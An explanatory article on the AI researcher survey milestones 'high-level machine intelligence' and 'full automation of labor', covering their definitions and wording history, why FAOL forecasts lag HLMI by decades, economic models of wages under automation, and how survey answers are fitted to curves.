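# High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor: what the two AI milestones mean and why forecasts for them lie decades apart

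## What the two milestones say and what each leaves out

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs a recurring survey that asks AI researchers when two milestones will be reached. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when they could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, reports that researchers in the latest round gave even odds of HLMI by 2042 and of FAOL by 2098. Those dates are 56 years apart, although the two questions look almost identical.

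The survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among people who had recently published in leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the 2022 and 2023 rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They call the gap surprising, since an occupation seems to be either one big task or a bundle of smaller ones, and say they do not know what accounts for it. Some of the confusion about the two numbers is easier to clear up, because it comes from readers misunderstanding what the FAOL question asks.

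### The HLMI question

The definition of HLMI stayed the same from 2016 to 2023. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the questionnaire shown to respondents, defines HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It instructs respondents to ignore the parts of a task where being human is itself an advantage and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

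"Unaided" rules out human help. A radiologist who works with an AI tool does not count, and neither does a program whose output a person has to check, however well the two perform together. The word leaves open whether one machine must do everything or a large collection of specialized machines would be enough, though the plural "machines" suggests the collection.

The phrase "every task" makes this milestone hard to reach. A task here is a unit of work with a recognizable result, such as translating a text or folding a shirt. AI Impacts neither defines the word nor lists the tasks, but nothing in the question limits them to desk work. Elsewhere in the same questionnaire, respondents date narrower feats, several of which need a body, such as folding laundry as fast as a clothing store employee, assembling any LEGO set, and beating the fastest human runners over five kilometers of city streets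 on two robot legs. Physical work therefore counts, and a researcher who pictures only software is answering an easier question. Because the milestone covers every task, it is not reached while people still do even one task better or more cheaply.

The phrase "better and more cheaply" sets two conditions. A robot that lays bricks faster than a mason but at three times the price does not meet the definition. This makes HLMI partly an economic milestone, and a stricter one than technical possibility alone. Respondents are not told whether the machine must outperform average workers or the best in the world, or whose wages it has to undercut. A cleaning robot might be cheaper than a cleaner in Zurich long before it is cheaper than a cleaner in Dhaka.

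The human-advantage exclusion comes with one example, being accepted as a jury member. The law requires jurors to be people, and better machine reasoning would not change that. The exclusion covers only this aspect of the task, so machines would still have to weigh testimony better than jurors do.

Feasibility means that machines able to do the work could be built, even if nobody builds or uses them, while adoption means that firms, governments and households use them. AI Impacts gives an exact test of feasibility only for a list of narrower tasks in part five of the seven-part questionnaire. A task passes if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year if it chose to. The HLMI question is in part one and has no such test, so respondents had to decide for themselves what feasibility meant. The answer lines blur the meaning slightly because they refer to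 the chance of HLMI "existing" by some date, which suggests a machine that has already been built.

Just before the answer boxes, respondents read an instruction to assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". Their HLMI forecasts therefore don't account for the possibility of, say, a war that shuts the laboratories.

### The FAOL question

AI Impacts asks a different random group of respondents about FAOL (774 people in 2023, against 1,714 for HLMI). The question defines an occupation as "fully automatable" when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. It keeps the HLMI question's exclusion for human advantages, including the jury member example, and its instruction about feasibility. Respondents first give dates for four present-day occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then name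 an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to become automatable, and date that too. Finally, they date full automation of labor, the point at which it would be possible to build machines that do the work of "any occupation" better than people and at lower cost.

An occupation is a kind of job, made up of many tasks and the responsibility for fitting them together. A truck driver steers, but also secures the load, fills in paperwork, argues with the depot about a late delivery and decides whether the road is too icy to go on. The questionnaire defines neither "task" nor "occupation", so respondents could picture an occupation as the sum of its tasks or as something more.

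"Any occupation" means all occupations, which press reports sometimes get wrong. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* explains FAOL as the point when "an occupation" becomes fully automatable. That is the definition of the first step, and it would make FAOL much easier to reach, since a single automatable job would be enough.

FAOL seems to have been meant as a second way to measure roughly what HLMI measures, rather than as a forecast of the labor market. The FAOL definition refers to an occupation as "the task". In the questionnaire file, the HLMI block is labeled "HLMI basic" and the FAOL block "HLMI via jobs". AI Impacts' account of the 2022 results calls FAOL "conceptually similar" to HLMI. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) explains that the organization sought forecasts of "something like human-level AI" in three ways,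 to reduce noise from framing biases it could not foresee: by asking directly, by asking at the end of a sequence about occupations, and by extrapolating from progress so far in each respondent's own subfield.

Still, the wording differs in ways that could matter. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues undisturbed. Strictly, then, respondents should allow for wars and collapses when dating FAOL but may ignore them when dating HLMI, which would push the FAOL date later. The FAOL wording also leaves unclear whether future occupations count. The four sample occupations are "present-day" and the last occupation to be automated is an "existing" one, but full automation covers "all occupations", so a respondent might include jobs that nobody has invented yet. FAOL may be more lenient in one respect, because it requires only that the machines "could be built", not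 that they exist.

### Three events, of which the survey covers two

A person who talks about machines taking over all work might have any of three events in mind:

- Machines could do every task. This is HLMI.
- Machines could do every occupation. This is FAOL.
- Machines really do the work of every occupation, and nobody is employed in any. This is actual full automation.

Respondents to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) estimate when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) will be reached. Neither question is about actual full automation, but FAOL's name suggests it is, and many readers take the FAOL date as the year by which researchers expect all jobs to be gone.

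*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organization RAND, also mistakes FAOL for a forecast of adoption. It states that the FAOL estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", but respondents read "Think feasibility, not adoption" at the top of the FAOL block and are reminded of this when they name the last occupation to become automatable. The mistake is odd because the report elsewhere separates technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society. (According to the report, language models drafted most of the text, and people then checked and revised it.) The sentence can't be defended as a loose reference to the cost condition, because the HLMI definition includes that condition too.

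Suppose that in 2060 engineers could build, for every occupation, a machine that does the job better and more cheaply than human workers, but voters everywhere banned the machines. FAOL would have arrived in 2060 even though nobody had lost a job.

Employers can also adopt machines that don't meet the definition. A bank may replace good telephone operators with a recorded menu that callers hate, because the menu costs almost nothing. The menu does the work, but not better than the operators did, as the definition requires. So actual full automation need not follow FAOL after a delay, and in principle it could come about through machines that are in some respects worse than the workers they replace.

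The table lists the issues people most often argue about and shows whether each one counts ("included") or does not count ("excluded") in deciding if each of the three events has happened.

| | Every task feasible (HLMI) | Every occupation feasible (FAOL) | Actual full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical work | Included | Included | Included |
| Jobs the law reserves for people | Eligibility for a jury excluded; other legal bars left unclear | Eligibility for a jury excluded; other legal bars left unclear | Included |
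| Jobs where customers want a person | Left unclear; probably excluded if they want a human as such | Left unclear; probably excluded if they want a human as such | Included |
| Cost | Included: machines must be cheaper | Included: machines must be cheaper | Excluded: no cost test, though cost affects what people adopt |
| Adoption | Excluded | Excluded | Included |

Some entries are unclear because the only example given is juries. Respondents have to decide for themselves how to treat a notary, or a doctor whose signature the law requires on a prescription. The natural reading is to ignore the legal bar but still count the skill, since a statute can prevent a machine from being used without preventing it from being built. But a respondent could also reason that a machine that cannot lawfully notarize a document cannot "accomplish" the occupation of notary, and give a very late date for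 that reason alone.

Customers who want a person raise a similar difficulty. Parents may prefer a human nanny because they expect a machine to miss things that a nanny would notice. That performance gap counts against the machine under both definitions. If they would still want a human even if the machine missed nothing, the preference seems to be the kind of human advantage that respondents should ignore, but AI Impacts gives no example of this sort. The problem is probably worse for FAOL, because it is easier to think of a job that people would want a human to hold, such as priest, than to find such a preference for a task like transcribing speech.

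### Where the wording came from

The term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) is older than ESPAI and was originally defined in terms of jobs. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report a poll from 2012 and 2013 with 170 respondents, including participants in AI conferences and some of the most cited authors in the field. The poll defined HLMI as a machine intelligence that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This definition has no cost condition and no exclusion for the advantages of being human, and it only requires a machine to match a typical person.

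Müller and Bostrom later wrote that it might have been better to specify whether "most" meant most professions or the professions that most working people have. These could differ a lot, because a handful of common jobs employ a large share of all workers. One expert objected that he or she could not say what a typical human is.

For the 2016 survey, AI Impacts made the definition of HLMI more demanding, partly because it feared people had taken the earlier one to mean a fairly low level of performance. It replaced "most professions" with "every task", and "at least as well as" with "better and more cheaply than". It moved occupations into a separate question at the end of the sequence about specific jobs. Müller and Bostrom's question already included the assumption about undisturbed science, in nearly the same words. AI Impacts seems to have kept that assumption when it adapted their question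 for HLMI, but the FAOL question never included it.

Walsh (2017) still used the older "most human professions" definition in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, a survey of some 300 experts in AI and robotics conducted only months after the first ESPAI. From then on, two surveys could both report a date for HLMI while using quite different definitions of it.

GovAI, a research center for the governance of AI, wanted a definition between the two. Its survey of 2,000 members of the US public defined *high-level machine intelligence* as machines performing "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human". The survey told respondents to ignore tasks that law or culture restricts to humans, again using jury service as the example. GovAI describes the ESPAI definition as stricter and interprets it as requiring machines to be better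 than all humans at all tasks. That is one possible reading of AI Impacts' phrase "human workers", but the ESPAI wording does not require it.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers that made this version more exact. "Almost all" became more than 90% of the tasks in O\*NET, a widely used dataset of what current occupations require. Machines had to be "collectively" able to do these tasks better than the median person paid to do each one in 2019, so no single machine had to do them all. The definition has no cost condition. It also excludes tasks that law or culture restricts to humans. It excludes these tasks entirely, whereas ESPAI respondents ignore only the part of a task where being human helps.

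The 2019 definition is easier to check than the ESPAI one because it names the tasks and fixes the year of comparison. It is also much easier to satisfy. Machines could still be unable to do up to a tenth of all tasks, and if those tasks were spread thinly across many jobs, many occupations would still need a person for something. Zhang and colleagues made a related change to their questions about narrower feats, asking when each would be "achieved and made public" instead of when it would be feasible, because an outsider can see whether something has been achieved. It is harder to establish whether a laboratory could do it within a year if it tried. The same difficulty applies to HLMI and FAOL, so either could arrive without anybody being able to prove it.

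The terms "high-level" and "human-level" do not reliably indicate any of these differences. Müller and Bostrom coined "high-level" to avoid "human-level intelligence", which they found elusive and likely to provoke resistance among the people they wanted to poll. GovAI kept "high-level" but added in a footnote that many would consider its definition equivalent to human-level machine intelligence. Zhang and colleagues use "human-level" for their 90% definition and "high-level" for the ESPAI one, and abbreviate both as HLMI. They reserved the ESPAI definition for people recontacted from the 2016 survey. AI Impacts itself presents HLMI and FAOL as measures of "human-level performance". That phrase understates what the ESPAI definition requires, because no human can do every task, let alone do each one better than the people who do it for a living.

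## Whether reaching one milestone means reaching the other

Whether it makes sense to forecast FAOL decades after HLMI depends on whether reaching HLMI would already mean reaching FAOL. Grace and colleagues think it would, or nearly would, whether an occupation is one large task or a set of smaller ones.

If nursing is itself one very large task, then "every task" includes it and HLMI covers it by definition. If nursing is a bundle of smaller tasks, such as changing dressings, measuring out drugs and writing up notes, then HLMI covers each of them, but it covers nursing as a whole only if machines that do every part better and more cheaply also do the whole better and more cheaply. That usually seems a safe assumption, because the costs of the parts add up to the cost of the whole and good parts tend to make a good whole, but it isn't guaranteed.

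On both versions HLMI is, if anything, the harder milestone. People do many things that belong to no occupation, such as settling a quarrel between their own children, and a literal reading of "every task" takes these in. (The words "human workers" in the definition suggest a narrower reading, on which only paid work counts.)

### The rule for forecasts

Suppose that HLMI does imply FAOL. Then every possible future in which HLMI arrives by 2050 is also one in which FAOL has arrived by 2050, and there may be other futures in which only FAOL has. The same holds for any other year t, so:

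P(FAOL by year t) ≥ P(HLMI by year t)

The median date is the year in which the probability reaches 50%. If a forecaster gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, the chance of FAOL by 2047 must be at least 50% too, so the median for FAOL can't be later than 2047. The same is true of the dates for a 10% or a 90% chance. Yet the survey's published median for FAOL is decades later than its median for HLMI.

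AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so no respondent can be shown to have contradicted themselves, but the problem remains. Grace and colleagues fit a probability curve to each person's answers and average the curves. If everyone in both groups held beliefs that obeyed the rule, the averages would obey it too, apart from chance differences between two randomly chosen groups.

The instruction to assume undisturbed science, which only the HLMI question includes, loosens the rule. Say a forecaster gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 if science goes on undisturbed, and thinks there is an 80% chance that it will. Her overall probability of HLMI by 2047 could then be as low as 40% (0.5 × 0.8), and her probability of FAOL by that year could also be as low as 40%, but no lower.

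HLMI arrives when machines can do the last remaining task, and FAOL arrives when they can do the last remaining occupation. In a hypothetical economy with four tasks, machines can do paperwork by 2028, drive by 2030, reassure patients by 2045 and stitch wounds by 2055. A trucker's job consists of driving and paperwork, so it becomes automatable in 2030. A surgeon's job consists of paperwork, reassuring patients and stitching wounds, so it becomes automatable in 2055, and both milestones are reached that year.

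If an occupation is nothing more than its tasks, it becomes fully automatable when machines can do the last of them. HLMI requires machines to be able to do every task, so full automation of labor can't come after HLMI. It can come before if the last task to become automatable isn't part of any occupation.

Because both definitions include the word "every," both dates also fall well after those for typical tasks. If each of ten independent tasks has a 50% chance of being feasible by 2040, the chance that all ten will be is 1 in 1,024. Real tasks aren't independent, because one advance in AI can make many of them feasible, but HLMI still can't arrive until the last of a very large number of tasks is feasible.

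### Jobs that are more than their tasks

Anyone who holds that FAOL will come later than high-level machine intelligence has to reject the premise that occupations are tasks or bundles of tasks. The obvious reason to reject it is that somebody has to coordinate the tasks and take responsibility for the result, and no list of tasks includes that work.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, start from the opposite assumption. They model the economy on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform all tasks humans can perform. They divide work into "atomistic" tasks much smaller than those in O\*NET. For example, O\*NET lists teaching economic theory as one task for economists, which Korinek and Suh break down into planning, recalling theories, preparing slides, making sense of students' questions, grading and so on, "all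 while keeping track of the plan". They count keeping track of the plan as further computation by the brain, so they treat coordination as another task.

They treat new occupations the same way. Prompt engineering, for instance, recombines old abilities such as drafting a request, reading the output and deciding whether to try again. If they are right, HLMI would cover even jobs that don't exist yet. But they assume this in their model and don't test it. A survey respondent may have in mind something like the O\*NET list, which has no entry for organizing the other entries. That respondent could reasonably think that machines will be able to do everything on the list before they can do the whole job.

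AI systems now carry out many of the tasks in AI research but do not yet do the whole job. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the leading AI companies are close to handing over "work execution" in research and development to their systems. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the code merged into its codebase. OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for each workday of human labor. Anthropic also rates more than 90% of its work at or above "AI collaborates", but that level is two steps below full autonomy on a six-level scale, and machines that need a human collaborator meet neither milestone.

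This doesn't refute the premise, because choosing which experiment to run might be another task that machines do worse than people. The same reply can be given to any other proposed missing ingredient. In a job with 20 steps, for example, a person might get 5% of the steps wrong but notice and fix four-fifths of those mistakes, while a machine gets only 3% wrong but notices none. The machine is better at each step, yet it finishes the job with no remaining errors 54% of the time, compared with 82% for the person. If noticing mistakes counts as a task, the machine is worse at that task, so HLMI has not arrived.

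The cost of handing work over is a harder case. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks, and a human worker costs $10 for each, or $100 in all. Ten specialized machines do them for $8 each, or $80, but each of the nine handovers between machines costs $3, which brings the total to $107. Even if machines handle handovers better and more cheaply than people do, a person who does the whole job alone doesn't need any. So machines can be cheaper at every task but more expensive for the job as a whole. In this case, high-level machine intelligence implies full automation of labor only if the whole occupation counts as a single task.

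Responsibility is difficult to classify. It could count as a task if it means the ability to weigh consequences carefully, but if it means being someone a court can punish, it looks more like an advantage of being human, which both questions tell respondents to ignore.

HLMI implies FAOL if "task" is broad enough to include whole jobs, but may not if it is narrow. Even on the narrow reading, a long gap needs further explanation. Software engineering, organizational design and AI research all consist partly of tasks, and at HLMI machines would do those tasks better than people. The machines' owners could use them to improve the handovers between tasks. For FAOL to lag by half a century, the problem of combining tasks into jobs would have to remain unsolved for that long despite this effort. Evidence that jobs today involve more than their separate tasks therefore supports only part of the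 argument for a long gap.

### Automating a job without doing its tasks

The converse, that FAOL implies HLMI, is also doubtful, because an occupation can disappear without machines being able to do its tasks. When cities replaced gas lamps with electric lights, the lamplighter's occupation disappeared, although no machine could do most of what a lamplighter did, such as climbing a ladder to light a lamp.

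Courier work could also be automated without the survey's two-legged robot runner, if wheeled vehicles and drones can deliver the parcels. Telephone agents spend much of their day calming customers who have received a wrong bill, and a company that stops sending wrong bills needs less of that work from either machines or people.

FAOL requires machines to be able to do every occupation, and we naturally judge an occupation by what it delivers. HLMI requires them to be able to do every task, which on a fine-grained reading includes steps that are no longer needed once a job is reorganized. On that reading, machines could become able to take over every occupation while people remained better at some task that no employer needed.

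One can fairly object that the lamplighter's real task was to light the street, which machines do. The more broadly one defines tasks, the closer the two milestones come. If each occupation is one task, they coincide, apart from tasks that belong to no occupation. But reorganizing work can only bring FAOL forward relative to HLMI, and survey respondents put FAOL later. To defend that order, one has to argue that occupations are more than their tasks, or that respondents pictured the two milestones differently in some other way.

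### Comparative advantage and the words "more cheaply"

Neither milestone implies actual full automation. Laws and customs can keep people in work, but even without them, some work might not be automated. In the model in *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), a study of growth and wages after AGI, AGI makes it possible to do all economically valuable work with computing resources, or "compute". Automating everything may still be wasteful, because compute is limited and has other uses.

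The economic principle behind this is comparative advantage. A producer has an absolute advantage in whatever it does better than others, and a comparative advantage in whatever it does at the lowest opportunity cost, meaning the smallest loss of other things it could have produced. Suppose that machines and people can both do research and care work, with these outputs per hour:

| | Units of research | Units of care |
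|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 20 |
| Person | 1 | 10 |

The machine has an absolute advantage in both. Suppose that machine-hours are scarce and a unit of research sells for a price p. A machine-hour can earn 100p in research, so anyone who wants to use it for care has to pay 100p. It produces 20 units of care, so each unit costs 5p. A person with an hourly wage of w produces 10 units in an hour, so each unit costs w/10. The person is therefore cheaper at any wage below 50p.

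An hour of human care frees half a machine-hour, which earns 50p in research. The person could earn only p an hour by doing research herself, so she and her employer both gain at any wage between p and 50p an hour.

*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post on Noah Smith's economics blog Noahpinion, illustrates the same point with dollar figures. In its example, an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in an hour's appointment and a human doctor produces only $200. But if the same computing power could produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering, using it for the appointment gives up $1,000 of value, so it makes sense for the human to see the patient.

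Whether machines have reached HLMI in the economy of research and care depends on what "more cheaply" means. At market prices they haven't, because machine care is better but costs 5p per unit, and a person's care costs less. The answer changes if "more cheaply" refers to the bare cost of production. Suppose electricity and wear on the hardware cost p per machine-hour. Machine care then costs p/20 per unit, while care from a person who won't work for less than p an hour costs at least p/10. Machines are now better and cheaper at both tasks, so they have reached HLMI even though the person still has work.

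AI Impacts doesn't tell respondents whether to use the production cost or the market price of machine time. The instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption" favors production cost, because the market price depends on what everyone else uses machines for. At market prices, the definition would come close to requiring that no employer could gain by hiring a person, which is nearly the same as actual full automation. The ambiguity affects FAOL equally, since care work is an occupation as well as a task. It can explain part of the gap between the forecasts only if respondents tended to think of market prices for occupations and production costs for tasks.

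Scarce compute can also delay adoption. In Restrepo's account, if compute is plentiful and algorithms are the obstacle, firms automate each kind of work as soon as it becomes feasible. If compute is the obstacle, they wait until they have enough of it to make automating that work worthwhile, and people meanwhile go on doing work that machines could do.

### Wages when machine-hours become plentiful

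Now suppose engineers keep building machines in the economy of research and care. The extra machine-hours go into research at first, so research becomes plentiful and its price falls relative to care. Eventually a machine-hour earns as much in care as in research, and machines begin to do both. An hour of human work yields half as much care as a machine-hour, so it is then worth half as much. If competition pushed the price of a machine-hour down to its cost of $1, a care worker would earn 50 cents an hour. She would still have a comparative advantage in care and could find work, but her wage would be too low to live on.

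A common objection to Smith is that compute will become so cheap that comparative advantage stops mattering. Smith replies on Noahpinion that more AI makes society richer, a richer society demands more AI, and so the opportunity cost of using AI keeps rising "without limit". Compute does have some opportunity cost as long as there isn't enough of it for every possible use. But the claim that this cost keeps rising is much stronger, because it requires demand for compute to grow faster than supply.

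Restrepo's model supports only the weaker claim. In the long run, the price of compute settles at a constant level above zero, and nobody earns more than it would cost to replace their work with compute. Wages therefore stay positive but stop rising with the economy, and labor's share of income falls toward zero. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, while all the computers in the economy perform about 10^21 today and could perhaps perform 10^54 in the distant future.

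Restrepo also argues that machines would eventually do every kind of essential work, perhaps alongside people. He calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and his examples include producing energy and advancing science. The number of human workers is roughly fixed while compute keeps growing, so any bottleneck work done only by people would hold back the rest of the economy. Only "supplementary" work, such as hospitality or crafts, might remain exclusively human. Wages for that work would be lower than the cost of the compute needed to replace the workers, or firms would automate it too.

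In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can collapse before machines are able to do every task. Machines can do the tasks below a certain level of complexity, that level rises over time, and the economy needs all the tasks in combination. If there are ten units of capital for each unit of labor, workers earn more than machines as long as machines can do fewer than 10/11 of the tasks, because labor is scarcer in the tasks only workers can do than capital is in the others. Past that point, there are more workers than the remaining human tasks need. Some move into automated tasks, where they compete with machines one for one, and a unit of labor earns the same as a unit of capital. In one example with these proportions, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks and then fall by about 85%.

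Saving can prevent the collapse, because new capital makes labor scarce again. In the "business as usual" simulation, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, some tasks always remain, and wages rise roughly in step with output, at about 2% a year. With the parameter values used, automation outruns saving and wages collapse if machines take over more than 18% of the remaining tasks each year. In a simulation where machines master every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. When machines master every task within five years, wages collapse after about three.

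The wage collapse is compatible with Restrepo's proof that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it. He argues that workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before, so a competitive economy has to pay them at least that much. But his starting point is an economy with no compute at all. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, the wage under full automation equals the wage with no automation. The collapse is a fall from the high level that wages reach in between, when machines do much of the work but the rest still requires people. Today's workers already benefit from a great deal of automation, so that fall is the more relevant comparison for them.

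Restrepo's argument also weakens if production needs something besides labor and compute, since the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for it. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* builds its case on such resources. It starts from a standard formula for output, Y = A × L^a × K^b, where L is labor, K is capital, A is the level of technology, and the exponents a and b are fractions. A competitive wage equals the output added by one more unit of labor, and AGI that can replace human workers acts like an enormous increase in L. If a is 0.6 and labor alone grows a hundredfold, wages fall by 84%. If capital also grows a hundredfold and the exponents add up to 1, wages don't fall. But if land, whose supply is fixed, accounts for a tenth of production, the exponents on labor and capital add up to only 0.9, and the same growth lowers wages by 37%.

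Better technology could more than offset this, and Epoch AI's author expects it may for many years. He doubts it can forever, since even 1% annual growth in productivity would multiply it by about 10^129 over 30,000 years. He guesses there is a one in three chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100 years. These are his own judgments, not outputs of the formula, but Korinek and Suh find something similar when they add a fixed resource to their model, where wages then fall to the return on capital even if some tasks always remain for people.

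Smith and his critics disagree less on this than the title of his post suggests. Smith concedes that comparative advantage protects workers only if something limits AI without limiting people. Chip factories might be such a limit, but energy and land are not, because people need them too, and AI's owners could bid up their prices until people couldn't afford food. He compares this to what happened to horses, which lost the competition with motor vehicles for urban land and human attention. *on comparative advantage and agi*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also cites horses and argues that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any given level.

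Falling wages also matter for the milestones, because they make it harder for machines to be cheaper than people. In the long run that Restrepo describes, machines can do all work, and people do only the work in which they cost no more than the compute that could replace them. Machines are therefore never strictly cheaper at market prices in the work that people still do. A respondent who judged "more cheaply" by market prices could expect machines to be capable of all human work within a few decades and still answer that HLMI or FAOL will never arrive.

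## What AI researchers forecast for each milestone

In all four rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), researchers have put full automation of labor (FAOL) more than half a century after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), even though on most readings FAOL can't come later than HLMI. The table gives the year by which respondents as a group saw a 50% chance of each milestone. The dates for the rounds up to 2023 come from Grace and colleagues, and those for the 2024 round from Portfolio, a press account of the latest paper.

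| Survey year | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap between the two forecasts was widest in 2022 and has shrunk by nearly half since then. But the ratio between the two expected waits, counted from the year of each survey, grew from 2016 to 2024. In 2016 respondents expected HLMI in 45 years and FAOL in 120, which is 2.7 times as long. In 2024 they expected HLMI in 18 years and FAOL in 74, which is more than four times as long. The ratio grew because the wait for HLMI fell by 60% and the wait for FAOL by only 38%.

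The gap is much smaller at low probabilities. In 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037. Those dates are only ten years apart, but they were four and 14 years away at the time, so the ratio is again between three and four. The FAOL forecast looks like the HLMI forecast stretched over a longer period, rather than shifted later by a fixed number of years. The 10% date for FAOL has also barely moved since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the first paper on the survey, reported that respondents then put it 20 years away, in 2036.

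Some of these numbers differ by a year or two between publications, which is small compared with the gap of 56 years or more between the two milestones. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) gave 2059 as the HLMI date from that year's survey, and Portfolio still uses that figure. Grace and colleagues later changed it to 2060 because of small changes to their code and data cleaning. The 2017 paper put FAOL 122 years away, in 2138, while the later figure is 120 years, or 2136, probably because of similar changes in processing.

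More importantly, the 2022 announcement could mislead readers because its headline forecast left out the FAOL answers. Grace called this a biased choice, since FAOL had produced "strikingly later estimates" in 2016. Someone who read only the headline would have learned that AI researchers expected human-level AI around 2059, but not that the forecast from other researchers in the same survey, who were asked about FAOL, was 2164.

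### Who answered

For its 2016 and 2022 surveys, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018) and ICML. For the 2023 survey, it added three conferences and a journal.

| Survey year | Venues | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NIPS, ICML | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 2,778 | 15% |
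| 2024 | The same six as in 2023 | 1,580 | 10% |

For the 2024 round, Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, which is where the 10% comes from. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580. (AI Impacts describes this round on its website as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023.)

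Portfolio doesn't report how many of the 2024 respondents answered each question. In 2023, 1,714 respondents gave forecasts for HLMI and 774 for FAOL. Because respondents are assigned to a question at random, the FAOL group shouldn't be more pessimistic than the HLMI group except by chance, and chance is a poor explanation for a large gap that has now appeared four times.

Chance could well explain some of the movement in FAOL forecasts between survey rounds. If the questions were divided in 2022 as they were in 2023, only about 200 people dated FAOL in 2022, and in 2016 only about 100. The 2022 forecast of 2164 is therefore much less certain than the 2023 forecast of 2116. Still, Grace and colleagues tested the drop between 2022 and 2023 among respondents who got one of the two answer formats, using Yuen's test, which compares averages after setting aside the most extreme answers. They found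 that chance alone would produce such a difference in FAOL only about once in 200 tries, and in HLMI about once in 10,000. Researchers did come to expect both milestones sooner during the fourteen months between those surveys, in which OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Given the response rates, people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to take part. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents and saying little about the survey's subject in its invitations. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of this bias and found none large enough to affect the results much. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI will become smarter than people, so enthusiasts probably didn't dominate the sample, but most of the forecasts come from people who hadn't thought much about the question before.

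A biased sample would shift both dates, so it wouldn't explain the gap between them. Differences between groups of researchers don't explain it either. In 2023, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest did, but random assignment spread these respondents across both questions.

Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks the 2024 round probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. The answers also date from December 2024, before the progress of 2025 and 2026, although AI Impacts published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. A survey taken now would probably produce earlier dates for both milestones. It is harder to guess whether the gap between them would be smaller, since it grew between 2016 and 2022 and has shrunk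 since.

Portfolio says it is still unclear why the gap is so large and suggests that differences in definitions and wording may contribute. Grace and colleagues wrote something similar about the earlier rounds.

### How three answers become a curve

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts randomly assigns each person one of two question formats and keeps it the same throughout the survey. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents give the number of years until they think the milestone will have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having happened. In the fixed-years format, they give the probability that it will happen within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

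AI Impacts then turns each person's three points into a full forecast by fitting a gamma curve, which starts at 0% today and climbs toward 100%. The curve is determined by two numbers, a shape k and a scale θ, and AI Impacts chooses the values that bring it as close as possible to the three points. The chance that the milestone arrives at time t is proportional to t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ), and adding up those chances from today to a given year gives the probability that the milestone has arrived by then.

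Take an invented respondent who answers the FAOL question in the fixed-years format. She gives it a 7% chance within 10 years, 13% within 20 and 30% within 50. A gamma curve with k = 1 and θ = 140 passes almost exactly through these points. With k = 1 the formula for the probability by year t is simple:

F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/140)

The curve reaches 50% when t is 140 × ln 2, or about 97 years. If she took the survey in 2023, her median is 2120. But she said nothing about any year beyond the fiftieth, so that date is extrapolated entirely from the shape of the curve.

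Suppose a colleague also gives a 30% chance within 50 years, but gives lower probabilities than she does for the near future, 2% within 10 years and 7% within 20. The curve that best fits his answers has a shape of about 2 and reaches 50% after about 76 years. His median is two decades earlier than hers, even though none of his probabilities is higher, because they rise slowly and then faster, and the fitted curve continues that acceleration.

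A gamma curve also always approaches 100% eventually, so every fitted forecast has a median year. A respondent might give FAOL a 30% chance within 50 years and think that it will most likely never happen. The fitted curve would then have a median even though her own forecast has none.

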